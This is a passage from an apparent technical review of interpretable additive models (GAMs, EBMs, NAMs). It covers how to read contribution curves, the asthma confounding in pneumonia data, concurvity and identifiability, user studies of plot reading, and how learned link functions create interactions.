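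The contributions are fixed amounts of log-odds, but they are not fixed amounts of probability. Here is the effect of the same +0.8 on patients who start from different scores:

| Score before | Risk before | Risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | +0.8 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 23.1% | +11.2 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.0% | +19.0 points |
| +3 | 95.3% | 97.8% | +2.6 points |

The odds rise by the same factor, 2.23, in every row, but the change in risk depends on the patient's starting score, and therefore on all their other features. So a curve gives a feature's exact effect on the score, but the effect on the probability differs from patient to patient. The same is true of any link that isn't a straight line, including one learned from the data.

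A contribution reported in percentage points depends on the order in which the features are added. In the invented example, age adds 11 points and blood pressure 10 when age comes first. When blood pressure comes first, it adds 6 points, taking the risk from 12% to 18%, and age adds 15, taking it from 18% to 33%. In log-odds, the order makes no difference.

Real models often have too many terms to list. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. One patient had a predicted probability of 93%, and the six largest contributions all came from drugs given during the last visit, including chemotherapy and treatments for its side effects. A doctor would see at once that this patient has cancer and is having aggressive treatment. The six contributions add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. But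 getting from the average rate of 8.9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.9 in the log-odds, so the six supply less than a third of the total. They summarise the prediction, which only the full list of contributions explains exactly.

### Ranking the features

With dozens of curves, a reader needs to know which to look at first. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe two common measures of a feature's importance. For centred curves they are

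mean absolute contribution = (1/n) Σᵢ |fⱼ(xᵢⱼ)|

variance = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢⱼ)²

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in case i. Microsoft's software uses the mean absolute contribution, according to InterpretML's *Group Importances*, a page of its documentation.

Mean absolute contribution and variance can rank features differently. Suppose one feature contributes +0.5 for half the cases and −0.5 for the others, while a rare condition contributes +3.8 for 5% of cases and −0.2 for the rest. The first feature has the larger mean absolute contribution, 0.50 against 0.38. The rare condition has the larger variance, 0.76 against 0.25, because squaring gives large contributions more weight. Mean absolute contribution suits someone who wants to know which features drive most predictions, but a hospital worried about rare dangers could overlook one if it used that measure.

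Caruana and colleagues mention other measures, such as the largest contribution a term makes for any patient and the fall in AUC when the term is removed. They found no single measure best and preferred a combination. When a model has fewer than about 50 terms, they prefer to keep the features in the groups that doctors are used to. All these rankings describe how the model uses a feature in one set of cases, so a feature that hardly varies in that set ranks low even if it matters a lot elsewhere.

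### The asthma curve

In the pneumonia data, 1,542 patients (10.9%) died. The features include the patient's history (age, asthma, diabetes, cancer), findings from the physical examination, blood tests and chest X-rays. Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM and then added ten pair terms, which they display as heat maps. On the test patients, the models scored as follows:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
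| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with ten pair terms | 0.858 |

The differences are small, and some may be due to chance, but using a model with readable curves did not reduce accuracy here. Part of the gain came from the shapes of the curves. Medical experts had divided age and the other continuous features into ranges for the logistic regression, and when the researchers gave the GAM with pair terms the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

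The new model contained the old asthma pattern, giving patients with asthma a negative contribution as if the disease protected them. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) report that in pneumonia data from 1989, the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. These effects appeared whatever type of model they used, so a black-box model would have learned them as well, but a doctor could see them in the GAM. Researchers in the 1990s had found only the asthma problem. From the curves, Caruana and colleagues also noticed the effects of lung disease and chest pain, and suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, seek help earlier and get more aggressive treatment.

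Treatment can affect other curves too. Lengerich and colleagues studied intensive care records in which risk rises with blood sodium, as doctors would expect, but falls again above 150 milliequivalents per litre. Above that level, the records show, doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Risk is also highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, and falls for those with severely raised levels, who were more likely to get a form of dialysis. A jump or reversal near a round number is therefore a reason to check whether doctors change treatment at that number.

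The curve alone can't show the reason for the effect, though. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports a similar pattern in severe sepsis, where 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of patients without asthma. These are raw rates, and only 125 patients had stable asthma. All the patients were already critically ill, so the reason can't simply be that those with asthma went to intensive care and the others did not. Applying the explanation from pneumonia to these patients would be a guess.

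### Predictive and causal effects

The asthma contribution describes exactly what the model does. It also fairly describes the hospitals' records, in which patients with asthma died less often than similar patients without it. It is wrong only as a prediction of what would happen to a patient sent home, which is what the hospitals wanted to know. The contribution is a predictive effect, which compares patients who differ in one feature under the care that hospitals gave at the time. A causal effect is the change in the outcome that would result from changing something, such as the treatment.

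An insurer could use the predictive effect to forecast deaths under unchanged care, but a hospital could not use it to decide whom to admit, because that decision would take away the care that made the prediction accurate. Lengerich and colleagues describe a worse misuse, in which a system recommends keeping creatinine very high because very high levels are associated with survival.

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) treats the hospitals' treatment policy as a confounding factor and warns that adding such factors to a model as extra features may not be enough. Adding treatment as a feature would not have helped in the pneumonia case, because nobody knows what treatment a patient will get when the hospital decides whether to admit them. Randomised experiments would answer the causal question directly, but sending asthmatic patients home at random would be unethical.

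An additive model at least makes the pattern easy to change. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The size of the increase has to come from medical knowledge, since the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment. The edit should come after training, because if the modeller deletes the feature and retrains, correlated features such as chronic lung disease can take over part of its effect.

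Test data are a poor way to evaluate such a repair, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. A model that keeps the asthma pattern may well score higher than a safer one without it. Hsiao and colleagues had a similar problem when they edited their earthquake model. They replaced the curves for groundwater depth, shaking and distance to the river with shapes that agree with physics, and corrected parts of the related pair terms. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80% to 75% and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80, mainly because the edited model predicted spreading at many sites where none had occurred. The original model therefore predicts better for Christchurch, even if some of its curves contradict physics. The edited one might do better in a different city with different soil, but testing that would require data from another earthquake.

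## Checking whether the curves can be trusted

The plot of a GAM's curve shows exactly what the model does, but several models with very different curves can make almost the same predictions. When that happens, the data don't determine the curves, and a plot partly reflects which ones the fitting procedure happened to produce. A curve is identifiable if only one version of it is consistent with the predictions.

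Centring the curves only stops constants from moving between them. It does nothing about concurvity, in which a function of one feature closely imitates functions of the others. (Pair terms and a learned link bring ambiguities of their own.)

### When one feature can imitate another

Suppose that h(x₁) is close to k(x₂) for every case in the data. Then for any number Δ,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) − Δh(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) + Δk(x₂)]

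Two models that give nearly the same predictions can have curves that look completely different. In an invented example, doctors record the width and area of tumours. A round tumour's width equals 2√(area/π), so a curve of area can imitate a straight line in width. Model A uses only the width and adds 0.10 to the score per millimetre. Model B moves a slope of 0.20 from the width curve to the area curve, so its width curve subtracts 0.10 per millimetre and its area curve adds 0.20 per millimetre of 2√(area/π).

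| Width (mm) | Area (mm²) | A: width | A: area | A: score | B: width | B: area | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | −1.50 | 0 | −1.50 | +1.50 | −2.98 | −1.48 |
| 20 | 310 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −1.03 | −0.53 |
| 30 | 710 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.01 | +0.51 |
| 40 | 1,250 | +1.50 | 0 | +1.50 | −1.50 | +2.98 | +1.48 |

With a logistic link, the two models' predicted probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. But in model A, wider tumours are more dangerous and area is irrelevant, while in model B, wider tumours are safer. More test data of the same kind would not show which model is right.

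The difference affects predictions when a new case breaks the pattern. A long, thin tumour of 40 by 10 millimetres has an area of about 310 square millimetres. Model A gives it a probability of 82%, and model B gives it 7%.

A table of correlations between the features can fail to show the problem. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) built a dataset in which x₁ follows a normal distribution around zero and x₂ is its absolute value. The two features are uncorrelated, because x₂ is large both when x₁ is very high and when it is very low, but a V-shaped curve of x₁ reproduces x₂ exactly. When the outcome was x₂, a neural additive model (NAM) spread the effect over both features, and the values of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

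Concurvity also depends on how flexible the curves are. If every case has a different value of x₁, a flexible enough network can fit a curve of x₁ through any set of values in the training data, including the values of f₂. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the easiest way for concurvity to arise in a finite sample, and proves that neither function is identifiable when the curve of x₁ matches f₂ exactly. Smoothness penalties make such a match harder to achieve, and they also influence which of the nearly equivalent solutions the modeller sees.

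### A simulation with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which the true formula is known. Features 1, 2 and 3 vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and the rest follow from them:

x₄ = x₂³ + x₃² + noise

x₅ = x₃² + noise

x₆ = x₂² + x₄² + noise

x₇ = x₁x₂ + noise

y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise

The noise in the features has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, so even a perfect model would have a typical error of about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues fitted NAMs to three sets of features, with five training runs each:

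| Features in the model | Typical error on test data |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| 1, 5 and 6 | 0.528 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 |

The errors of the two small models differ by about 0.01, which is about how much the errors varied between runs. Feature 3 can replace feature 5 because x₅ is almost x₃², which makes x₅³ almost x₃⁶. Someone who saw only the model with features 1, 3 and 6 would conclude that feature 5 doesn't matter, although the formula for y includes feature 5 and not feature 3.

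That model still captures a real effect, because raising x₃ does raise the outcome by raising x₅ and x₄. An engineer who can control x₃ may even prefer this model. But neither small model fully accounts for what drives the outcome.

Many models can predict almost equally well but describe the data differently. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Zhang and colleagues think a single identifiable model may be enough for automating a decision, where people mainly need predictable behaviour. They consider it unsafe for someone who wants to learn about the data to rely on a single feature set chosen for its low error.

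### A penalty on correlated curves

Siems and colleagues propose choosing among the equivalent models during training. For p features, they measure the average absolute correlation between the values of the curves:

R = 2/(p(p − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ |corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

Training then minimises the prediction error plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For three curves with pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, R is 0.4. The penalty would be large for model B in the tumour example, since its two curves have a correlation close to −1.

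Correlations between the curves are a useful check because, if the curves are all uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. The curves can then cancel one another out only if each is flat, which rules out exact concurvity.

The main test trained 60 randomly initialised NAMs on California Housing for each setting. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other out. The penalty made both curves small and hardly changed the curve for median income. It also made the importance of most features vary less between runs.

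The typical error rose from 0.58 to 0.64, or by about $6,000 per house. Siems and colleagues consider this a modest loss of accuracy. But linear regression had an error of 0.728 on this dataset in the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, so the penalty removes about 40% of the curves' improvement over straight lines. A modeller can choose a weaker penalty by plotting the error against R for many values of λ and stopping before the error starts to climb. On the census income data, the curves were already almost uncorrelated, so the penalty had little to correct.

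The penalty also doesn't identify which of two interchangeable features matters. When Siems and colleagues gave a NAM two identical features, the penalised model relied on one of them, and which one depended on the random starting weights. In the housing data, the importance of latitude and that of longitude each fell into two clusters across the 60 runs, which suggests that some runs relied more on latitude and others more on longitude. Each model is easier to read, but a reader who sees only one run would not know that another relies on a different feature. At a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, the penalised model did pick the truly predictive feature more often.

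Siems and colleagues report that the penalty partly succeeded on the seven-feature simulation. It cut R from 0.22 to 0.03 and lowered the share of variance explained from 80.8% to 79.3%. Features 1, 6 and 5 became the three most important, as they should be. Without the penalty, feature 5 had ranked fifth. But feature 2, which is not in the formula for the outcome, still had an importance of 0.070, compared with 0.088 for feature 5.

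Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated curves can still be dependent. Their example is the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. As they strengthened the penalty, the correlation between the two curves fell, but the curves remained nonlinearly related, and a reader still could not tell what each feature contributed. They suggest penalising a measure that detects any kind of dependence. Siems and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that nonlinear relationships remain in their own example with identical features.

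The example from Zhang and colleagues does not isolate the effect of concurvity, though. The smaller of two numbers is an interaction, which no pair of curves can represent under an identity link, so some of the confusion would remain without any concurvity. A simpler and possibly more serious objection is that when two correlated features both affect the outcome, their true curves will usually be correlated too, so the penalty pushes the fitted curves away from the truth.

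### Equally accurate learners with different curves

Concurvity is one reason curves differ, and the learner's own tendencies are another. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) studied these tendencies by fitting nine kinds of GAM to ten classification datasets. Three of the nine were splines, the EBM and a greedy version of the EBM that always updates whichever feature helps most. Two more used the boosting package XGBoost, restricted to two-leaf trees. Another was the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which penalises every jump between neighbouring values and so tends to produce flat stretches. The last three were logistic regression and two crude variants of it.

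The six flexible learners had average AUCs between 0.862 and 0.866, against 0.853 for logistic regression, but their curves could still conflict. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 Florida defendants used to predict who will reoffend, the greedy EBM's curve for race was almost flat, while the splines gave race a strong effect. FLAM's curve for time in custody was flat, while the spline curve rose steeply. The three models' AUCs were 0.745, 0.743 and 0.742 and varied by about 0.015 between runs, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them.

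A flat curve for race is weak evidence that race plays no part in the data. A learner that tends to use few features can attribute the effect of race to correlated features, such as postcode, where a reader is less likely to look for it. Chang and colleagues recommend learners that spread effects over many features for finding bias.

Sparse models can also predict worse for small groups. Chang and colleagues used the census income data to compare the ordinary EBM with the greedy EBM and with an EBM that had no race feature. The table shows the change in log loss (the average negative log-likelihood per person), so a positive number means worse predictions.

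| Group | People | Greedy EBM | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
| White | 27,816 | +5.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 3,124 | +5.4% | +1.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | +5.6% | +0.7% |
| Native American | 311 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Other | 271 | +19.1% | +1.0% |

Removing race hardly changes the overall loss because 85% of the people are white, but it makes the predictions for Native Americans 5.6% worse. AUC can also hide a difference, because it only measures whether a model ranks people correctly. The greedy EBM's AUC was 0.928 against 0.930 for the ordinary EBM, but its loss was 5% higher. The COMPAS results are less consistent. The greedy EBM's loss was 6.5% higher for Asian defendants and 2.3% lower for Native Americans, but those groups contain 31 and 11 people, too few to support a conclusion.

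Learning methods also differ in how well they fit jumps. In intensive care records from MIMIC-II, one feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip this measurement for healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. The EBM and FLAM both showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which would alert an attentive reader to the filled-in values. The splines could not change that sharply, so their curve was too low for much of the range from 300 to 600 and understated the risk of patients who really had those values.

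The EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively at these thresholds, but another of their experiments makes this less certain. They kept the real features but replaced the outcomes with random draws from a fitted GAM, so that they knew the true curves, and then refitted every learner. When the true curve for blood pressure was a smooth spline, the tree-based models still had a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A dip at a round number may therefore come from the learner and the distribution of the values, even when treatment is a plausible explanation.

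In these experiments, each learner was best at recovering curves of its own kind. Chang and colleagues therefore scored each one by its worst result over five sources of true curves, on a scale from 0 for the worst learner to 100 for the best. Averaged over six datasets, FLAM scored 54, boosted two-leaf trees 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall, but on this measure the EBM was only three points above the splines.

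A more recent comparison found much better agreement. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to California Housing in four ways, including a NAM, backfitting with small neural networks, and bagged two-leaf trees. The curves for median income coincided over the whole range. Those for house age, latitude and longitude coincided where data were plentiful and disagreed mostly in the sparse tails.

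This seems to conflict with the unstable housing curves that Siems and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that their version of the data contains district totals, such as bedrooms and households, which all grow with the size of the district, while Di Cecco's contains averages. Even so, average rooms and average bedrooms in Di Cecco's data have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco warns that methods may agree on such features because they all favour smooth curves, not because the data determine the answer.

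### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Both tumour models are easy to read, but at most one of them can be right about width. In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) separates these issues by analysing only how well a person can understand the function a model computes and deliberately setting aside whether that function fits the world.

According to Räz, people understand a GAM in two steps. They first grasp its form, a sum in which no feature's contribution depends on another feature. Because of this form, they can then examine each curve separately in a plot. Both steps are needed, because people would learn little about the whole model from a plot of one curve if that curve changed with the other features, and they can't tell what the curves look like just from knowing that the model is a sum.

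Räz compares GAMs with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). MARS builds its predictions from hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a cut-off and a straight line on the other, and it can multiply hinges of different features to represent interactions. The modeller then groups the terms by the features they contain, starting with single features, then pairs, and so on. Like the additive form of a GAM, this grouping shows which features act alone and which act together, and the reader can then plot the groups with few features.

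GAMs and MARS are simple in different respects. A GAM has no interactions, but its curves can have almost any shape. MARS allows them, but it uses simpler pieces and drops features that contribute little. Räz concludes that interpretability has at least four dimensions: the number of features, the size of the model, how nonlinear each feature's effect is, and how complex the interactions are. A model can be more interpretable on one dimension and less on another, so models can't all be ranked on a single scale.

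Experiments suggest that people who look at a GAM's plots often don't understand them, even though the model can be readable in principle.

### How well people read the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model of census incomes. Six had plots from Microsoft's GAM software, and the other five had plots from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction of a black-box model among the features. The researchers built the session around six common problems, most of which they planted in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike at 38.

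On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant with GAM plots said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two columns recorded education. This is a case of concurvity, which splits the effect between the columns and makes each look less important. The participants still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

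Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They again assigned GAM or SHAP plots at random, and for about half of the participants they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People with GAM plots answered more factual questions correctly and found the work less demanding than people with SHAP plots did. The rearranged plots lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but few participants voiced a specific suspicion, and the rearrangement made no significant difference to how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated it as more ready than not.

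The survey had no group without plots, so it could not show whether plots are better than nothing. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group in an experiment with 119 practitioners, who again answered questions about the income data and a model. The control group wrote code to produce its own explanations, with some hints. People who received ready-made GAM or SHAP plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive versions of the tools did not help either and took more effort to use.

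The researchers attribute this to people stopping at the first answer that seems good enough, which a finished plot gives them quickly. The headline figure covers GAM and SHAP plots together, so it does not measure the harm from GAM plots alone. The control group may also have done better because writing code forced them to look at the data. That would still be a reason to have readers test a curve before they accept it.

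### Checks to run on a fitted model

One check is to refit the model on several random samples of the rows and plot the curves on top of one another. For a NAM, this includes varying the random starting weights. Curves that vary a lot between refits deserve little trust, whatever their average looks like. But a stable curve can still be unidentifiable, because the learner may settle on the same one of several equally good solutions every time. For example, an EBM that visits the features in turn will split an effect about equally between two identical columns in every refit. For the same reason, a narrow confidence band does not rule out concurvity.

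To measure concurvity, an analyst can fit an additive model that predicts the values of one fitted curve from all the other features. If that model explains nearly all of the variance on held-out rows, the other features can closely approximate the curve. A feature with a nearly flat curve needs a different test, because concurvity may have shifted its effect into other features' curves.

**Dropping one feature of a suspicious pair** shows whether the data can separate the two. They cannot if the test error hardly changes but the partner's curve does. In the tumour example, removing area from model B would change the slope for width from −0.10 to about +0.10. It is safer to report the sum of the two contributions, which is much better determined than either one and is nearly the same in models A and B for every tumour in the table. The test error needs checking for each group of people as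 well as overall, because in one test the loss for Native Americans rose by 5.6% while the total rose by 0.2%.

**Comparing two learners with different tendencies**, such as an EBM and splines, helps show whether a curve can be trusted. If their curves differ where there are few cases, the data are probably too sparse to show which is right. If they differ over a sharp jump, the spline may have smoothed over a real one, or the jump may be an artefact of the trees. One can test this as in the experiment with known curves, by drawing new outcomes from the spline model's predictions, fitting the EBM to them and checking whether the jump returns. If it does, the original jump is poor evidence of a real threshold, because the spline model has none. If the curves differ over a broad trend despite plenty of data, Di Cecco advises suspecting that at least one learner has not finished training, but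 concurvity can cause the same difference.

Analysts can check each conclusion against several models that predict about equally well. To find these models, they can vary the learner, the random start, the penalty and the set of features, and keep every model whose test error is within the normal variation of the best. In the seven-feature simulation, feature 1 would have the same rising curve in both small models, but the claim that feature 5 doesn't matter would hold in only one. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving domain experts such a collection instead of a single model, because an expert may know which of two correlated features could plausibly affect the outcome.

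A team can also test the people who review its plots by planting an error in a copy of its data, such as the spike at age 38, and seeing whether they find it.

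## How a learned link function captures interactions

Suppose an outcome is exactly the product of two features, where x₁ is 1 or 2 and x₂ is 1 or 10. The features interact because raising x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the outcome when x₂ is 1, but adds 10 when x₂ is 10. An additive model with the identity link has to add the same amount both times. If all four combinations of values are equally common, the best single amount is 5.5.

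| x₁ | x₂ | Outcome | Best additive fit | Outcome minus fit | Logarithm of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.25 | +2.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4.25 | −2.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12.25 | −2.25 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 17.75 | +2.25 | 3.00 |

The interaction disappears on the logarithmic scale, where raising x₁ adds 0.69 and raising x₂ adds 2.30, regardless of the other variable's value. A GAM whose link is the exponential function therefore reproduces all four outcomes exactly without a pair term. An unknown-link model has to find this link from the data.

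Using an exponential link differs slightly from fitting an additive model to the logarithms of the outcomes. The link applies to the mean outcome, so the model can still be fitted when individual outcomes are zero and have no logarithm. With noisy data the two methods also estimate different quantities, since the link models the logarithm of the average outcome, which differs from the average of the logarithms.

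### How one curve creates many interactions

A small increase in feature j changes the additive score s at the rate fⱼ′(xⱼ), and the prediction F(s) changes with the score at the rate F′(s). The effect of feature j on the prediction is the product of the two rates:

effect of j = F′(s) · fⱼ′(xⱼ)

The features j and k interact if this effect changes as xₖ changes. Since xₖ enters the formula only through s, differentiating once more gives

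interaction of j and k = F″(s) · fⱼ′(xⱼ) · fₖ′(xₖ)

If the link function F is a straight line, its second derivative F″ is zero and the features don't interact. Where F bends, any two features interact if their own curves both slope at that point. With ten such features, F alone produces 45 pairwise interactions.

The curves of an EBM are steps and have no useful slopes, but the same reasoning works with differences. If one feature adds a to the score and another adds b, their interaction is

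F(s + a + b) − F(s + a) − F(s + b) + F(s)

In the product example this is 20 − 2 − 10 + 1 = 9. For a straight line it is always zero.

Because all the interactions come from one curve, they follow one pattern. Any two features that raise the score strengthen each other's effects where F bends upwards and weaken them where F bends downwards. For the logistic link, F″ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive for probabilities below one half and negative above, so every pair's interaction changes sign at the same probability. If age, smoking and blood pressure all raise the score, a single link can't make age and smoking strengthen each other while age and blood pressure weaken each other at the same score. Dividing any pair's interaction by the product of the two features' effects gives F″(s)/F′(s)², which is the same for every pair at a given score s.

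Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* shows how it can arise even when every mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden score. The paper uses two curves, F, to convert the score s into fitness. With F(s) = eˢ, a mutation that adds 0.5 to the score raises fitness by 0.65 from a score of 0 and by 4.79 from a score of 2, so helpful mutations have increasing returns. With F(s) = 1 − e⁻ˢ, the same mutation raises fitness by 0.39 from a score of 0 and only 0.05 from a score of 2. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* treats a simple nonlinearity of this kind as one of two distinct origins of epistasis.

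Real data often fit this description fairly well. According to *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, studies of proteins typically find fewer significant interactions between particular mutations after fitting one such curve. That doesn't prove that the hidden score exists because, as the paper points out, the curve may also absorb the limits of the measuring instrument or a mixture of several specific interactions.

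### Interactions that depend on the scale

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. One of their examples uses lung cancer risk estimates from Gustavsson and colleagues (2002). Compared with people who had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high with smoking alone, 10.2 times as high with asbestos exposure alone, and 43.1 times as high with both.

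The last figure would be 30.9 if the extra risks added up and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The estimate of 43.1 has a 95% interval from 20.1 to 88.6, so the data are compatible with no interaction on the additive scale but show a clear negative interaction on the logarithmic scale.

A scale between the additive and multiplicative scales removes the interaction. Raising each relative risk to the power 0.57 gives about 5.78 for smoking, 3.76 for asbestos and 8.54 for both, and 5.78 + 3.76 − 1 = 8.54. A learned link could find this curve, but nobody could explain what a unit on that scale means. Berrington de González and Cox warn against simplifying a model in a way that makes it this hard to interpret.

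The right scale also depends on the decision. Gustavsson and colleagues wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The answer depends on how many cancers would be prevented per person who quits, which is calculated by adding and subtracting risks. A curved link can remove an interaction from the score, but the interaction remains in the predicted risks, and anyone acting on those risks still needs to examine it.

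Psychologists have argued about the same problem since the 1970s. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that when an experiment measures the probability of a correct response, its results, and interactions in particular, mean little until the researcher specifies how that probability relates to the underlying quantity of interest. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, apply the argument to research on forgetting and ageing, and conclude that removable interactions can't support unambiguous claims about mental processes. Bounded scales are a common cause of the problem, as *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* notes. On a 100-point test, a student who already scores 98 can gain at most 2 points from extra teaching, even if they learn as much as everyone else.

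No increasing link can remove an interaction in which an effect changes direction. Beral and colleagues (2005), whose results Berrington de González and Cox also discuss, studied one type of hormone replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. Users of the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of non-users among women with a body mass index below 25, but 0.67 times the risk among women with an index of 30 or more. In a GAM, the therapy adds the same amount to every woman's score, so if F is increasing, the therapy either raises every woman's predicted risk or lowers it for all of them.

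### The ratio test

Some interactions are out of reach even though no effect changes direction. To see which, divide the effect of feature j by the effect of feature k. The factor F′(s) appears in both and cancels:

effect of j / effect of k = fⱼ′(xⱼ) / fₖ′(xₖ)

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of a Generalized Additive Model*, use this cancellation to work out the curves before they know the link. The cancellation also gives a test of the model. Because the right-hand side contains only xⱼ and xₖ, a third feature can change the two effects only by multiplying both by the same factor.

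A learned link function applied to a sum of single-feature terms cannot represent x₁ + x₂x₃. Adding 1 to x₁ raises the outcome by 1, while adding 1 to x₂ changes it by x₃, so the ratio of the two effects depends on x₃. When x₃ is 0, adding 1 to x₂ does nothing. When x₃ is 2, it raises the outcome by 2, twice as much as adding 1 to x₁. Under an increasing link, x₁ would need the larger step in the score in the first case and the smaller step in the second, but neither step can depend on x₃ in an additive score. The model needs a pair term for x₂ and x₃ to represent this function.

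The function (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1 expands to x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which includes an interaction term. For features above −1, an additive model with a link function can still represent it exactly, using the curves log(1 + x₁) and log(1 + x₂) and the link F(s) = eˢ − 1. The ratio of x₁'s effect to x₂'s is (1 + x₂)/(1 + x₁). If the product had a third factor, 1 + x₃, it would multiply both effects and leave their ratio unchanged.

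With only two features, there is no third feature to vary, so the test is instead whether the logarithm of the ratio of the partial derivatives can be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. For (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, this logarithm is log(1 + x₂) − log(1 + x₁), so the function passes. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives this test for economists, who face the same mathematical problem because a consumer's preferences determine a utility function only up to an increasing transformation.

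Bergstrom's example of a failure is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², and four of its values are enough to show why:

- The outcome is 3 both at (1, 1) and at (3, 0). Under an increasing link, equal outcomes need equal scores, so f₁(1) + f₂(1) = f₁(3) + f₂(0).
- The outcome is 17 both at (3, 2) and at (8, 1), so f₁(3) + f₂(2) = f₁(8) + f₂(1).
- Adding the two equations and cancelling leaves f₁(1) + f₂(2) = f₁(8) + f₂(0).

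The outcomes at (1, 2) and (8, 0) would therefore have to be equal, but they are 7 and 8.

The condition must hold for more than one pair of features. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics describes the condition for a single pair as much weaker than additivity, and (x₁ + x₂)x₃ shows the difference. The effects of x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so that pair passes for every value of x₃. But the ratio of x₃'s effect to x₁'s is (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, which depends on x₂, so that pair fails.

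Bergstrom also states a converse, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu. If at least three features matter, an increasing link and an additive score exist exactly when, for any group of features, the values of the other features never change which of two sets of values for the group gives the higher outcome.

### What an increasing link leaves readable

If F is increasing, a rising curve means a rising prediction for every case. The curves also show how much of one feature offsets a change in another. Suppose a model of heart disease adds 0.3 to the score for ten more years of age and subtracts 0.1 for each weekly hour of exercise. Three more hours of weekly exercise then offset ten more years of age for every patient, whatever the link function.

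As with a logistic link, a feature's effect on the prediction depends on the case's starting score. Suppose the learned link rises in a straight line from 1% at a score of 0 to 2% at a score of 1, then in a steeper line to 40% at a score of 2. Ten more years, which add 0.3 to the score, raise the risk by 0.3 percentage points for a patient with a score of 0.2 and by 11.4 points for a patient with a score of 1.2. Readers can learn the logistic link once and use it for every model, but a learned link is different each time, so its plot belongs next to the feature curves, preferably with a histogram of the scores.

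The heights of the curves also no longer have fixed units. Horowitz and Mammen point out that one can double every curve and stretch the link to twice its width without changing any prediction. A rise of 1 in the score therefore has no standard meaning, unlike a rise of 1 in log-odds. The rescaling affects all the curves equally, so comparisons within a model still hold, including the ranking of features by mean absolute contribution. To compare two models, an analyst must first put both on the same scale. Horowitz and Mammen do this by making each curve average zero and scaling the curves so that their mean squares sum to 1.

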